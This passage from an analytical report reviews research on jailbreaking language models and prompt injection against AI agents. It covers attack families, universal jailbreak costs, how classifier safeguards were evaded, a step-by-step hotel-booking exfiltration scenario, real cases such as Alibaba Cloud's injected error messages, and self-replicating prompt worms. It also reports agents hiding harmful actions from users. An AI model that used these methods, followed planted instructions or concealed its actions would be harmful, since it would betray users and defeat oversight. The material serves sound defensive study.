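Young found that TEMPEST succeeded on 97% of requests against Kimi K2, a Chinese model, and on 42% against Kimi K2 Thinking, a version that reasons at length before it answers. Young treats this as a controlled comparison because both have the same architecture and size. However, the developer released them as separate models, and additional training may explain part of the difference. One pair of models is also weak evidence for a general claim. The model that wrote the attacks also judged whether the responses were harmful, and a second judge agreed with it on 79% of a sample.

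Other evidence on reasoning is mixed. Researchers at OpenAI, which sells reasoning models, reported in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) that giving two of its models more computation while they answered made many attacks less successful, with some important exceptions. In one study Young reviews, 35% of attacks succeeded against DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and 39% against its non-reasoning counterpart. In another, attackers cut a model's refusal rate from 98% to below 2% by tampering with its visible reasoning. Young suggests that reasoning helps against general attempts to trick a model but becomes a weakness when an attack targets the reasoning itself. This fits the studies he cites, but he didn't test it. If he is right, part of the benefit in his own experiment may disappear once attackers adapt.

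### Successive models from one company

Comparing successive models from the same company controls for some of the differences between companies. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, attacked three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests. Franco used two methods on all three. In the tree search, another model tries many versions of a prompt and develops the promising ones. In the persuasion attack, the attacker gets one attempt at rewording the request. Franco counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models, all from other companies, agreed that the answer was harmful.

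| Attack success rate | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 (newest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both attacks together | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |
| Tree search | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Tree search, where the model answered | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Persuasion | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Persuasion, where the model answered | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

Robustness improved from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 and then fell. Much of Fable 5's advantage under tree search came from returning no answer to 44% of prompts. A blank answer stops the attack, but Franco didn't measure how often the model returned one to harmless requests. Under persuasion attacks, the difference between the Fable models remains when blank answers are excluded.

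Franco acknowledges that he used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1 than against the other two, so a better attacker may explain some of its extra failures. He argues that a better attacker should have raised the success rate everywhere, yet the success rate of tree search on requests concerning child safety fell by almost half between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The attacker is therefore unlikely to explain all the extra failures, but only a rerun with the same attacker would settle the question. Franco's laboratory also develops HackAgent, the free tool that ran the attacks, so it has an interest in showing that the tool finds weaknesses. The tests left out the monitoring that surrounds a deployed model.

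Old tricks that relied on fixed disguises, such as codes and role-play templates, had almost stopped working. They succeeded in fewer than 0.2% of about 47,000 attempts against each of the two older models. Testing with only these disguises would have made both models seem almost perfectly safe.

A faulty judge can also create an apparent difference between models. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) initially measured attack success rates of 16.8% against Llama 3 and 40.8% against its successor, Llama 3.1. The automatic judge looked for standard refusal phrases but missed those written with curly apostrophes. These missed refusals made up nearly half of the apparent successes against Llama 3.1. A second judge, which assessed the content of the responses, gave rates of 17.2% and 18.4%. That judge has not been properly checked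 against human judgement either, so the study is better evidence about judging than about the two models.

### Engineering effort or capability

The AI Security Institute (AISI) concludes that the strength of a model's safeguards depends mostly on how much effort and money the company puts into building and testing them. Its best evidence comes from comparisons within single models, where AISI's experts needed far longer to break the safeguards on biological weapons than those on other subjects. Since the model's general capability is the same in both cases, the difference must come from something else, such as the extra protection that companies give to biology. Effort may not be the whole explanation, since AISI also points out that companies can more easily guard a subject with few harmless uses without refusing legitimate questions.

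None of these studies measured effort directly, for example in staff hours or spending, so the conclusion rests on ruling out capability and on knowing which companies added which safeguards. It also fits the results for the 12 defences, where GPT-5 Mini, a small and cheap model, resisted the adaptive search better with no added defence than Gemini 2.5 Pro did with most of them. Since size cannot be the reason, the difference may come from how the two companies trained their models, though the experiment did not test this.

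Further training does not always make a model more robust, either. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared a small Qwen model with a version that had received extra safety training. With the extra training, PAIR's success rate fell from 98% to 75%, but that of a gradient attack rose from 36% to 67%. In another model, Tulu 3, template attacks succeeded on 50% of requests after an early stage of training and on 90% after the last, as the developers continued to improve the model for other purposes.

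Most of the measured improvement therefore seems to come from engineering, and it is greatest against the attacks and subjects the engineers planned for. Capability may contribute through reasoning, at least until attackers learn to target it. A cleaner test would give the same safety training to models of very different capability and let attackers adapt to each one. The Qwen2.5 comparison comes closest, but its largest model has only 7 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading commercial system is likely to have.

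## Jailbreaks: breaking the safeguards of language models

Companies put much of their robustness work into the safeguards that jailbreaks are meant to defeat. The resources needed to find a jailbreak matter for the argument's second premise, which concerns what attackers have the resources to do. The company's chance of noticing a jailbreak matters for the third premise, since people who misuse a model do not report that its safeguards have failed.

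### Refusal training and screening

A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection, and some of the knowledge it picks up is dangerous. Developers then train it on sample requests, rewarding helpful answers to ordinary requests and refusals of harmful ones. This refusal training makes the model unlikely to use its dangerous knowledge when a request looks harmful, but does not erase that knowledge.

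A model that refuses more readily also tends to reject legitimate questions more often. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports biology safety tests in which refusal training was the only safeguard. GPT-5.4 responded safely to 96.1% of the most dangerous requests but refused about 30% of the harmless ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, refused only about 1% of the harmless requests, but its rate of safe responses to the most dangerous ones was lower, at 94.3%.

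Companies therefore add screening classifiers, separate models that read the prompt, the answer or both, and block what they classify as harmful. OpenAI considers no single safeguard sufficient against determined misuse. For GPT-5.6, a fast classifier checks whether a conversation concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model compares the conversation with the company's rules and can block the answer. On a set of deliberately difficult cases, this system flagged 94.8% of the biology conversations it should have caught and 80.6% of the cybersecurity ones. OpenAI can also restrict or ban accounts that keep triggering alarms.

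### Why refusal training fails

In *Jailbroken* (2023), Wei and colleagues proposed two causes: competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

Competing objectives arise because developers train one model to do several things, including following instructions and refusing harmful requests. These usually don't conflict, but an attacker can make them conflict by adding an instruction that looks harmless but is hard to follow while refusing, such as a demand that the answer open in an agreeable tone. The model has learned not to refuse harmless instructions, so it follows this one. Text that opens by agreeing seldom goes on to refuse, so a model trained to write plausible text is then even less likely to refuse. Claiming that the request is for research also exploits competing objectives, because it strengthens the case for helping.

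Mismatched generalisation means that a model has abilities its safety training does not cover. The model learned to read rare languages, computer code and unusual encodings from the text it was first trained on, but developers wrote their examples of refusal mostly in ordinary language. *From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024), a survey of jailbreak research, gives the example of Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. A model may correctly decode a harmful request written in Base64 but fail to refuse it.

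This is a form of distribution shift. A jailbreak can exploit any harmful request that a model can understand and answer but does not reliably refuse. Encoding a request changes P(x), the kind of input the model receives, but the right response is still a refusal, so this is covariate shift, like a new stain on a tissue slide. Like the CoinRun agent, the model keeps its skill in the new setting but loses the behaviour its developers intended. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) also defines jailbreaks in these terms, as "adversarial or out-of-distribution prompts". Unlike in the hospital example, an attacker chooses the shift, and will choose one that the developers missed.

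Developers can widen R by adding examples of refusal in more languages and formats, but attacks that combine several tricks make this harder. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) argues that safety training tends to overfit to the patterns in its examples, so tricks that a model resists one at a time may succeed together. Broader examples also help less with competing objectives, because a useful model must still follow instructions. Both explanations fit the known attacks, but it is hard to say how much each cause contributes because many attacks seem to exploit both.

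### Families of attack

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the non-profit research group FAR.AI, collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from published research, code archives and online forums. The main families work as follows:

- Role-play attacks place the harmful request inside a story or a character's speech.
- Completion attacks present it as a gap in a document or a computer program.
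- Impersonation attacks claim an authority that the user does not have.
- Encoding and translation attacks put it into a form that safety training covered thinly.
- Planted-history attacks invent earlier turns of the conversation in which the model seems to have complied.
- Follow-up attacks press for more after the model's first reply.
- Search attacks use a program that keeps altering the input according to how the target responds.

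### Universal and narrow jailbreaks

People regularly post screenshots of a chatbot saying something it should have refused to. Most of these show narrow jailbreaks, which work on one request or a few similar ones. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, explain why a universal jailbreak is especially useful to someone without training who wants to carry out a complex scientific process. Such a person needs help with nearly every step, because one missing step can stop the project. The answers have to be detailed and specific, and they have to be reliable because a novice cannot tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one. A universal jailbreak meets these needs by making the model behave almost as if it had no safeguards.

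A universal jailbreak also reduces the attacker's work and the risk of being caught. Suppose a project raises 30 questions, and each needs its own narrow jailbreak that takes two hours to find. The attacker needs 60 hours, and every failed attempt gives the company another chance to notice. A universal jailbreak that takes seven hours to find covers all 30 questions, and its finder can share it with others. Narrow jailbreaks can still be dangerous, since an expert who is stuck on a single step may need only one answer.

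Researchers define a "universal" jailbreak differently, so their results are not directly comparable. Timm and colleagues require success on at least 75% of the requests in a domain. Sharma and colleagues gave testers ten questions and looked for a jailbreak that made the model answer all of them with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

### Measuring safeguards in expert hours

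AISI measures a safeguard's strength by how long its own experts take to find a universal jailbreak. By December 2025, it had found one in every system it had tested. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk about this work by a member of the team, gives some of the times listed in the table.

| Comparison | Weaker safeguards | Stronger safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
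| Recent models from two companies, biological misuse | 30 minutes | about 5 hours |
| One model, other harmful requests against biological misuse | 10 minutes | about 5 hours |
| An open-weight model against a well-defended closed one | 20 minutes | about 5 hours |

The time needed rose about fortyfold, from 10 minutes to over 7 hours, partly because the experts broke the older model with an attack that was already public but had to devise a new and complicated one for the newer model. If someone published the new attack, other people could break the newer model in minutes until the company blocked it. The new attack was also nearly as effective, succeeding on 89% of requests, compared with 98% for the old one.

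Davies calls expert time a "pretty rough metric". It depends on who the experts are and what they already know, and AISI expects a novice to need far longer. For a skilled attacker, though, seven hours is one day's work. The measurements therefore support the second premise for skilled attackers, even against the best-defended systems of 2025. They also show that safeguards had become a real obstacle for everyone else. Davies does not expect the situation to stabilise, because his team has responded to each improvement in defences with a more sophisticated attack.

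### Open-weight models

An open-weight model lacks most of what protects a closed one. The person running it can leave out the screening classifiers, and cheap, well-known techniques can remove the refusals it learned in training. If someone discovers a jailbreak, the developer cannot fix the copies that people have already downloaded. An attacker who runs the model on his own computer also has no account to close, so the third premise is nearly always true of open-weight misuse at the level of the model itself.

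One possible defence is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. AISI reports early evidence that this can work without depriving the model of useful knowledge, but considers it unclear how precise or effective the method will be in practice. It would also offer little protection in a subject like cybersecurity, where the skills that help an attacker are mostly those of an ordinary programmer.

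Weak safeguards on open-weight models limit how long safeguards on closed models can keep a dangerous ability out of general reach. AISI cites outside estimates that open models trailed the best closed models by four to eight months in late 2025. If that gap persists, even a perfect safeguard on a closed model would delay general access to the ability by about that long. AISI argues that safeguards are worthwhile because such a delay gives governments and defenders time to prepare.

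### Measuring safeguards in dollars

FAR.AI tested how cheaply an attacker could break the leading closed models. Timm and colleagues combined their building blocks into 1,500 attacks. A program chose the parts at random for 1,000 of them, and an experienced tester put together the other 500. In July 2026 the team published results for four companies' latest models, covering five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

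Running every attack on every request would have taken too many resources, so the team tested in three stages. They first tried each attack on eight requests per domain. Attacks that succeeded on at least half moved on to 24 new requests, and those that succeeded on at least half of these moved on to all 72 requests in the domain. The team called an attack universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72.

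| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |

The $14,000 figure is from FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It is a statistical lower limit, since the team had no successful attack from which to calculate a price. All the dollar figures assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for ranking models than for predicting what a criminal would spend.

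An attacker can choose which model to attack, so what matters is the lowest price of breaking any model capable enough to help. That price was $58, for Grok 4.5, or $24 for cyber requests alone, and Anthropic and OpenAI can't raise it by improving their own safeguards. FAR.AI argues that the remedy is already available, because other companies run defences against every type of attack that succeeded. This supports AISI's view that robustness depends mainly on effort. It also suggests that the prices are low because known methods aren't being used, which a company could correct fairly quickly.

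The count of working attacks is probably too low, because the automatic judge missed 23.6% of the real successes among 600 answers that people labelled by hand. If it missed that share throughout, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and fall below the 75% threshold. The judge wrongly counted only 2.3% of the failures as successes. It did not check whether the answers were scientifically correct.

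Even with no successes in 1,000 random attacks, the true success rate could be up to about 3 in 1,000 at the 95% confidence level. The building blocks can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so if the sample was representative, as many as 300,000 working combinations could remain. That is less likely because the 500 expert-guided attacks also failed on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, even though they worked far more often than random ones on the weaker models.

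### Why AISI broke models that FAR.AI could not

AISI found universal jailbreaks in models where FAR.AI found none. According to OpenAI, AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including long tasks in which the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then strengthened the safeguards, but a configuration error kept AISI from checking the final version. FAR.AI later tested GPT-5.5 and found no universal jailbreak in any domain.

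The same thing happened with GPT-5.6. OpenAI reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the July 2026 launch, often within hours. OpenAI worked to block each one AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to turn up similar ones. A few days after the launch, FAR.AI began testing GPT-5.6 Sol with its 1,500 attacks and found no jailbreaks.

The main reason is probably that FAR.AI left out adaptive search, because running one for every attack and request would have been too expensive. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. Their test is therefore static, and a zero on it is open to the same doubt as the near-zero rates that Nasr and colleagues overturned. Franco's adaptive tree search did get some harmful answers from Fable 5, but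 it built a separate prompt for each request, so it did not produce a universal jailbreak.

The tests also differed in other ways. For GPT-5.6, AISI could read the reasoning of the model that screens conversations, knew the exact wording of its rules and saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. Ordinary attackers have none of this, so "within hours" understates how long they would need. Before FAR.AI began testing, OpenAI had also patched the jailbreaks that AISI reported. But special access is a weaker explanation for the GPT-5.5 result, since OpenAI's account of that test does not mention any.

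OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of graphics-chip time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, then tried the best one on CyberGym, a set of hacking tasks. With blocking turned off, the jailbroken model completed 83.0% of the tasks, almost the same as without the jailbreak. With the safeguards on, the attacker completed 10.0%, and after OpenAI's patch, 0%. The 0% measures resistance to one attack that the engineers had already studied. AISI expects further jailbreaks, and that expectation is a better guide to how an expert would fare with a new one.

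FAR.AI's and AISI's results are consistent because they apply to different kinds of attackers. In mid-2026, someone recombining public jailbreak techniques would probably have failed against the two best-defended models but broken the other two for a few hundred dollars at most. A skilled team that could adapt its attack would probably have broken all four.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's "Constitutional Classifiers" gives the most detailed published account of how a screening system works and of its drawbacks. The method starts with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what is forbidden and what is allowed. For chemical weapons, the list forbids purifying restricted chemicals but allows explaining school chemistry. A language model writes thousands of sample requests and answers for each category, and a program then translates them, rephrases them and wraps them in known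 jailbreaks. The developers train two classifiers on these examples. When a new danger appears, they can edit the list and generate new examples.

The input classifier reads the user's prompt. The output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. After each token it estimates

p = the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, given the part written so far.

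If p rises above a set limit, the system stops the answer there. It has to act early, because the user has already read everything up to that point.

Sharma and colleagues tested two versions of a classifier safeguard. They invited 405 people to attack an early version and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. After an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody had got adequate answers to all ten test questions, but this version refused far too many harmless requests to be practical. The team then built a usable version and tested it automatically. It blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts that it had not seen in training, while the same model without classifiers blocked 14%. It refused an additional 0.38% of real users' requests and raised the cost of running the model by 23.7%. The 3,000 hours of human attacks are therefore weak evidence that the usable version is secure, and its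 95% figure comes from a fixed set of attempts rather than from attackers who could adapt.

Attackers later broke the two-classifier design. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report four universal jailbreaks against their own version of it, which took an average of 27 hours each to find. Some attackers scattered pieces of a harmful request through innocent text, so the input classifier did not flag it. Others had the model answer in code words, which the output classifier did not flag because it checked the answer without the question.

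Anthropic's remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. It was harder to fool but cost 50% more to run, so the team looked for savings. They first put a small classifier in front of it to screen all traffic and pass on only the suspicious tenth. In the final system, they replaced that small classifier with a linear probe, which reuses numbers the guarded model has already computed while writing:

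p = σ(w · a + b).

Here a is the list of the model's internal signals, w and b are weights learned in training, and σ converts the total into a probability. For one open-weight model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this calculation takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier, which tends to make different mistakes, and the system then combines their scores.

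The team paid outside testers to try to jailbreak each system into answering eight questions about weapons. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it got the system to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail a model without safeguards would give.

| System | Computation (two classifiers = 100) | High-risk jailbreaks found | Queries by testers | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
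| Two classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and exchange classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

If the two-classifier system added about 24% to the cost of running a model, as Sharma and colleagues found, the final system would add less than 1%, which is too little to be a good reason for a company to go without such a safeguard. False refusals are also rare now, at no more than one request in 2,000, and some of the refused requests were presumably harmful. But most of that improvement came before the new designs, since the rate for the retested two-classifier system was already down to 0.073%.

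The evidence for greater robustness is weaker. Even if the final system were no more robust than the two-classifier one, there would be about a 15% chance that it accounted for so few of the 14 jailbreaks found in the two systems. The testers also faced different questions and rewards in different rounds. All the researchers work for Anthropic, which sells the models the classifiers protect, though FAR.AI's failure to break Fable 5 gives some independent support to Anthropic's safeguards.

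Paid testers can also miss jailbreaks that stronger attackers find. In 569,000 queries, none of them got the system with the small classifier in front to answer all eight questions with a single jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for this system, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

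## Prompt injection: taking over AI agents through what they read

In a prompt injection, an outsider attacks the user of an AI agent by planting instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page, an email or a file. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) give the example of an online PDF whose hidden text makes an email assistant delete its owner's messages. They treat prompt injection as a different problem from jailbreaking because in a jailbreak the user attacks the model's safeguards, although some techniques work for both.

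Several protections against jailbreaks do little against prompt injection. The attacker doesn't need an account, so the company can't stop him by closing one. A classifier that looks for questions about nerve agents won't flag an instruction to forward a file, which is a routine task for AI agents. The user won't notice a good attack either. The damage depends mostly on the agent's permissions and hardly at all on whether the model knows anything dangerous. The argument's fourth premise, about the scale of the harm, therefore depends on what people connect their agents to.

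### One stream for instructions and data

A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of a web page as one long sequence of tokens. From that sequence it calculates

P(next token | developer's instructions, user's request, web page).

Any token in the sequence can change the model's output, including those the attacker wrote. Developers put markers around the web page and train the model to give the user's request priority. But the markers are also tokens, and the priority is a learned tendency that can fail on unfamiliar input, just as refusals can. Shkolnikov (2026) argues in *Composable Trust for Language Models* that nothing in the model's architecture separates instructions from data, so any real boundary has to come from outside the model.

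Databases once had a similar weakness. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form that asks for something else, such as a surname, and the database runs it. *Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) draws the same comparison. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the surname separately, so that the database never treats the surname as a command. This fix isn't available for language models, because they have no separate channel for data.

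Training a model to ignore every instruction in a document wouldn't work either, because users often want the agent to follow them. Someone who asks an agent to install a program expects it to follow the installation guide. Whether an instruction is an attack depends on what the user wanted, and the model has to infer that from the same stream of text that contains the instruction.

### From a web page to a tool call

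*What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) describes how an agent uses tools. A program called a wrapper passes the user's request to the model, along with a list of available tools. The model produces either an answer or a structured request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the wrapper runs the tool and returns the result to the model without notifying the user. This repeats until the model produces an answer.

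Suppose a user asks her agent to find the cheapest hotel near a conference, and the agent has a browser and access to her email. An attack could then go as follows:

1. The model requests the browser, and the wrapper fetches a hotel's page.
2. The page contains a passage that human visitors don't see. It presents a search of the user's email as a necessary step in getting the price.
3. The wrapper adds the whole page to the model's input, where the passage joins the user's request.
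4. The model requests the email search, and the wrapper runs it, because email is on the list of tools.
5. The model requests another page from the attacker's site, and that request carries the search results with it.
6. The model tells the user which hotel is cheapest.

The wrapper never broke its rules, and the user got her answer. The attack required an agent that read hostile text, had access to private information and could send that information out.

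### The 2025 competition

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a public competition that Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran in March and April 2025 with sponsorship from the UK's AI Security Institute and several model developers. Almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models for a share of $171,800. The organisers hid the models' names and placed the models in 44 scenarios with simulated tools and rules to follow. One agent, a medical clerk, had to keep each patient's records from the other patients. Another sold medicines and was not allowed to charge more than $35 for a vial of insulin. Automated judges scored the attacks, and experts from the British and American governments' AI institutes heard appeals.

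Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded. Every model broke its rules in every type of scenario. The paper reports higher success rates because it counts successes per user session, and a session could include several attempts.

| What the agent did wrong | Attack typed by the user | Attack planted in other material |
|---|---|---|
| Revealed confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
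| Produced prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Took a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All violations | 5.7% | 27.1% |

Planted attacks succeeded nearly five times as often as typed ones, and the gap was widest for actions. Some of the gap may come from easier scenarios, however, because participants chose their own targets and the two columns don't cover the same mix of scenarios.

The organisers then tested 4,700 of the successful attacks on 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. With one attack per scenario, the models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios. With ten, most models broke them in close to 100%. All of these attacks had already worked on some model, so the rates apply to an attacker who starts with a good collection.

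Attacks that worked on the more robust models also tended to work on the weaker ones, and models from the same company shared weaknesses. One attack text, with only the harmful task changed, worked in 58% of scenarios against Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% against Llama 3.3 70B, another company's model. An attacker therefore doesn't need to know which model an agent uses.

### Results from 2026

Gray Swan's next competition dealt only with planted attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent's final answer also showed no sign of the attack. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Because these rates are per attempt, comparing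 them with the 27.1% from 2025 can't show an improvement.

The concealment rule provides some evidence on the third premise, that nobody catches the failure in time. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts. In about half of those, its final answer also met the judges' criteria, which always included concealment, so a user who read only the answer would not have known about the action. Opus 4.5's final answer met the criteria in about a quarter of the attempts in which it took the harmful action.

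Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which tool call they had to produce. A real attacker usually has to guess both. But the rates are too low in another respect, because they average over every failed experiment, while a real attacker would experiment first and then use only what worked. When the team repeated successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5, the hardest model to break, worked between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, whose models were tested, co-wrote the paper.

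Gray Swan repeated the competition through August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Kurakin and colleagues write that by that autumn, fewer than 1% of the attacks reused from the competition worked on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Because this test was static, and adaptive attacks have exposed the weakness of such tests for other defences, the Google DeepMind team built a stronger attacker. Sixteen copies of a model, in eight teams, searched for a text that would make the target call a particular tool. They posted notes on shared boards and could look up each other's best attempts. The table shows how many of 100 scenarios each target withstood when the attacker was Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest model.

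| Target | Withstood 150 attempts | Withstood all attempts (up to 320) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87 | 66 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3 | 1 |
| Kimi K3 | 5 | 1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1 | 1 |

Argon is far more robust than its predecessors. When weaker models attacked it, it withstood 150 attempts in at least 96% of scenarios. That rate dropped sharply, to 87%, only when the attacker was a copy of Argon. Better models are also better attackers, and in this test the attacker's improvement offset some of the defender's.

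The unwanted actions were harmless, such as logging a blood-pressure reading during a task about tutoring. A model that takes such actions might still refuse to wipe a disk, so the table may overstate how often these models would do something plainly malicious. Kurakin and colleagues reply that individually harmless steps can add up to an attack, as when ransomware lists files, encrypts them and deletes the originals. The team also switched off Google's defences outside the model. In a smaller test on different tasks, with those defences on and only 25 queries allowed, the attack succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash. The study includes no models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

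*INFUSE* (October 2026), a broader benchmark, found that on average 19.6% of attack runs compromised the agent according to a judging model, or 15.4% according to a simpler check. Models openly refused in at most 1% of runs.

### Cases outside the laboratory

In the latest confirmed case, Alibaba Cloud admitted in December 2026 that its service had returned error messages containing instructions for AI agents, as The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports. A developer had been using an agent to run ordinary queries on his cloud account, and some of the replies included instructions to send back his login name, his computer's internet address, the location of his code, and the agent's own task and instructions. The company described this as a measure against suspected automated abuse and said it would stop phrasing such requests as prompts.

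The developer handed over no data, and there is no evidence that any agent did, though Alibaba Cloud has not said whether it received any. The case still undermines the common precaution of letting agents read only trusted sources, because the messages came over a properly certified connection from a supplier the user was paying.

Researchers at the security company Salt Labs broke into a commercial agent called Manus with one email, according to TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*. Manus had detected their earlier attempts and warned the user. It detected this one too, but only after decoding and running the program hidden in the email. The program was a harmless test, and Manus's developer has fixed the flaw, but if the program had sent data away, the warning would have come too late to stop it. TechRadar also cites a 2026 survey in which 36% of consumers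 had given agents access to their email and 20% to financial accounts.

Interest in attacking AI agents seems to be getting more serious. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) counted four research teams that broke AI agents within ten days in July 2026. A month later, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks. No losses are known from the Alibaba and Manus cases. But an injection that works well leaves the user with a normal-looking answer, so some successful attacks are probably missing from the public record.

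### Injections that copy themselves

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Cohen and colleagues showed that a piece of text can do the same among AI assistants, and named their example Morris II after the internet worm of 1988. It relies on what they call an adversarial self-replicating prompt. If G is the model and x is the prompt, then

G(other text + x) → harmful output + x.

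The model's output contains the prompt again, so whoever receives that output receives the attack.

They built two versions, neither of which requires anyone to click on anything. One targets assistants that store incoming email and look up old messages when they draft a reply. The hostile email stays in the store until a later message causes the assistant to retrieve it. The assistant then writes a reply that contains the prompt and some of the user's private information, and the recipient's assistant stores that reply. The other version targets applications in which the model's output determines what the program does next. The prompt, hidden in a picture, makes the assistant forward the message immediately.

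Cohen and colleagues ran these experiments on virtual machines, using an email application they had written and models that are now old. A revised version used 2,000 messages from 20 employees of Enron, the bankrupt energy company whose emails are public. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), one configuration compromised a new assistant with about one in five of the messages it generated.

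That figure allows a rough estimate of what wide spread would take. As with a disease, a worm grows only if each infected assistant infects more than one other on average:

n × s × p > 1,

where n is the number of messages an infected assistant sends before somebody cleans it up, s is the share of recipients with a vulnerable assistant that hasn't yet been infected, and p is the chance that a message infects such an assistant. With p = 0.2 and every recipient vulnerable, six messages are enough. If only one recipient in ten has such an assistant, it takes more than 50.

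Several conditions raise these numbers. Agents that run the same model share its weaknesses, although the competitions show that many attacks work on more than one model anyway. Frequent contact raises n, and agents can set up contact that nobody planned, as OpenAI's agents did when they improvised a shared message board during the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Write access lets the infection last. In *AgentWorm* (2026), the infected agent writes the hostile text into a file that it loads every time it starts, and passes the text on through shared channels. Models tend to paraphrase the text as they copy it, so the worm needed an added check to keep it intact.

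*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) adds that permission to read can be more dangerous than permission to write, because injected instructions reach an agent through what it reads. Security engineers usually treat reading as the safer permission. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) describes another demonstration, in which an injection spread between coding assistants through shared code repositories.

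These were all demonstrations, and none of the studies documents a worm spreading among agents in ordinary use. The analysis of the Enron test states that Morris II showed such a worm was feasible and was not spreading on public email. The revised paper by Cohen and colleagues describes a filter that caught every copy of the worm in their tests and wrongly flagged 1.5% of other messages. The filter also worked against new versions of the worm, but the abstract reports no test against an attacker who knew about the filter.

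*AgentCanary* (2026) points out that one poisoned web page or document can trigger an attack each time any agent reads it. An attacker may therefore not need a worm, because a single popular page could reach more agents than a fragile chain of emails.

### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

Training and filters are meant to stop the model from following hostile text. Other defences restrict what can happen when the model follows it anyway. The simplest is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires. The hotel agent didn't need access to the user's email, and without it the agent couldn't have carried out the hidden passage's instruction to use it.

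Limiting agents this way makes them less useful, because people use them to do many things. An assistant that answers email must read private messages, take in text from strangers and send messages out, which is all the hotel attack required. Its owner can insist on approving each message before it is sent, but then she does part of the work herself, and after many harmless requests she may start approving them without reading them.

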